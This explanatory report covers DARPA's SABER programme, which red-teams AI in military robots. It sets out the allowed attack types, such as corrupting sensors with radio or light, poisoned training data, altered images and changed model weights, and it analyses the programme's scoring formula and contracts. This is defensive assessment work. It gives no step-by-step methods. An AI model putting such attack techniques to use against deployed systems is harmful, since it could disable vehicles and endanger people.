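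The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions.

DARPA limits its SABER programme to attacks that work through the AI. The call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), defines the intended effects as manipulating an AI system's output and so "degrading or denying the system operation". The red team may use radio or light to corrupt a sensor that feeds the model, but not take over a vehicle's steering directly. Bastian (2025), in slides of the same title, excludes traditional electronic-warfare effects, and DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also rules out cyber attacks on the other side's command nodes.

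SABER covers some of the attacks that stop a machine. Blinding a camera clearly qualifies. Overloading the perception software probably does too, since DARPA accepts tampering with a model's environment, though its examples are mostly altered images, poisoned data and changed model weights. Cutting a pilot's radio link does not qualify. The designers of the drone exercise take such jamming as given, because the drones are autonomous so that they can complete the mission without a pilot.

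The scoring rewards a standstill. Bastian's formula for the red team's effectiveness is:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the three weights are equal and T and C are both 0.5. An attack that cuts the vehicle's average speed from 8 m/s to 2 gives P = 0.25 and a score of 2.4. One that stops it completely gives P = 0 and a score of 3. (For drones, the slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator of P, which would give a more damaging attack a lower score. Bastian presumably means the success rate under attack.)

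DARPA planned to start in November 2025, and contracts followed in 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks that deceive a model, which suggests that deception will get much of the attention.

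No test results appeared to be public by early December 2026, and many may never be. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, and DARPA must approve publications. The intended users include the Pentagon's operational testing office.

Even full SABER results would leave out information that designers of a fallback need. DARPA told bidders that SABER assesses vulnerability and "is not interested in defense", though the red team will share what it learns. The scoring formula gives the red team the same score whether a vehicle detects the attack and brakes safely or drives into a ditch, because the average speed is close to zero in both cases. A team that wanted to compare backups would have to record the damage separately.
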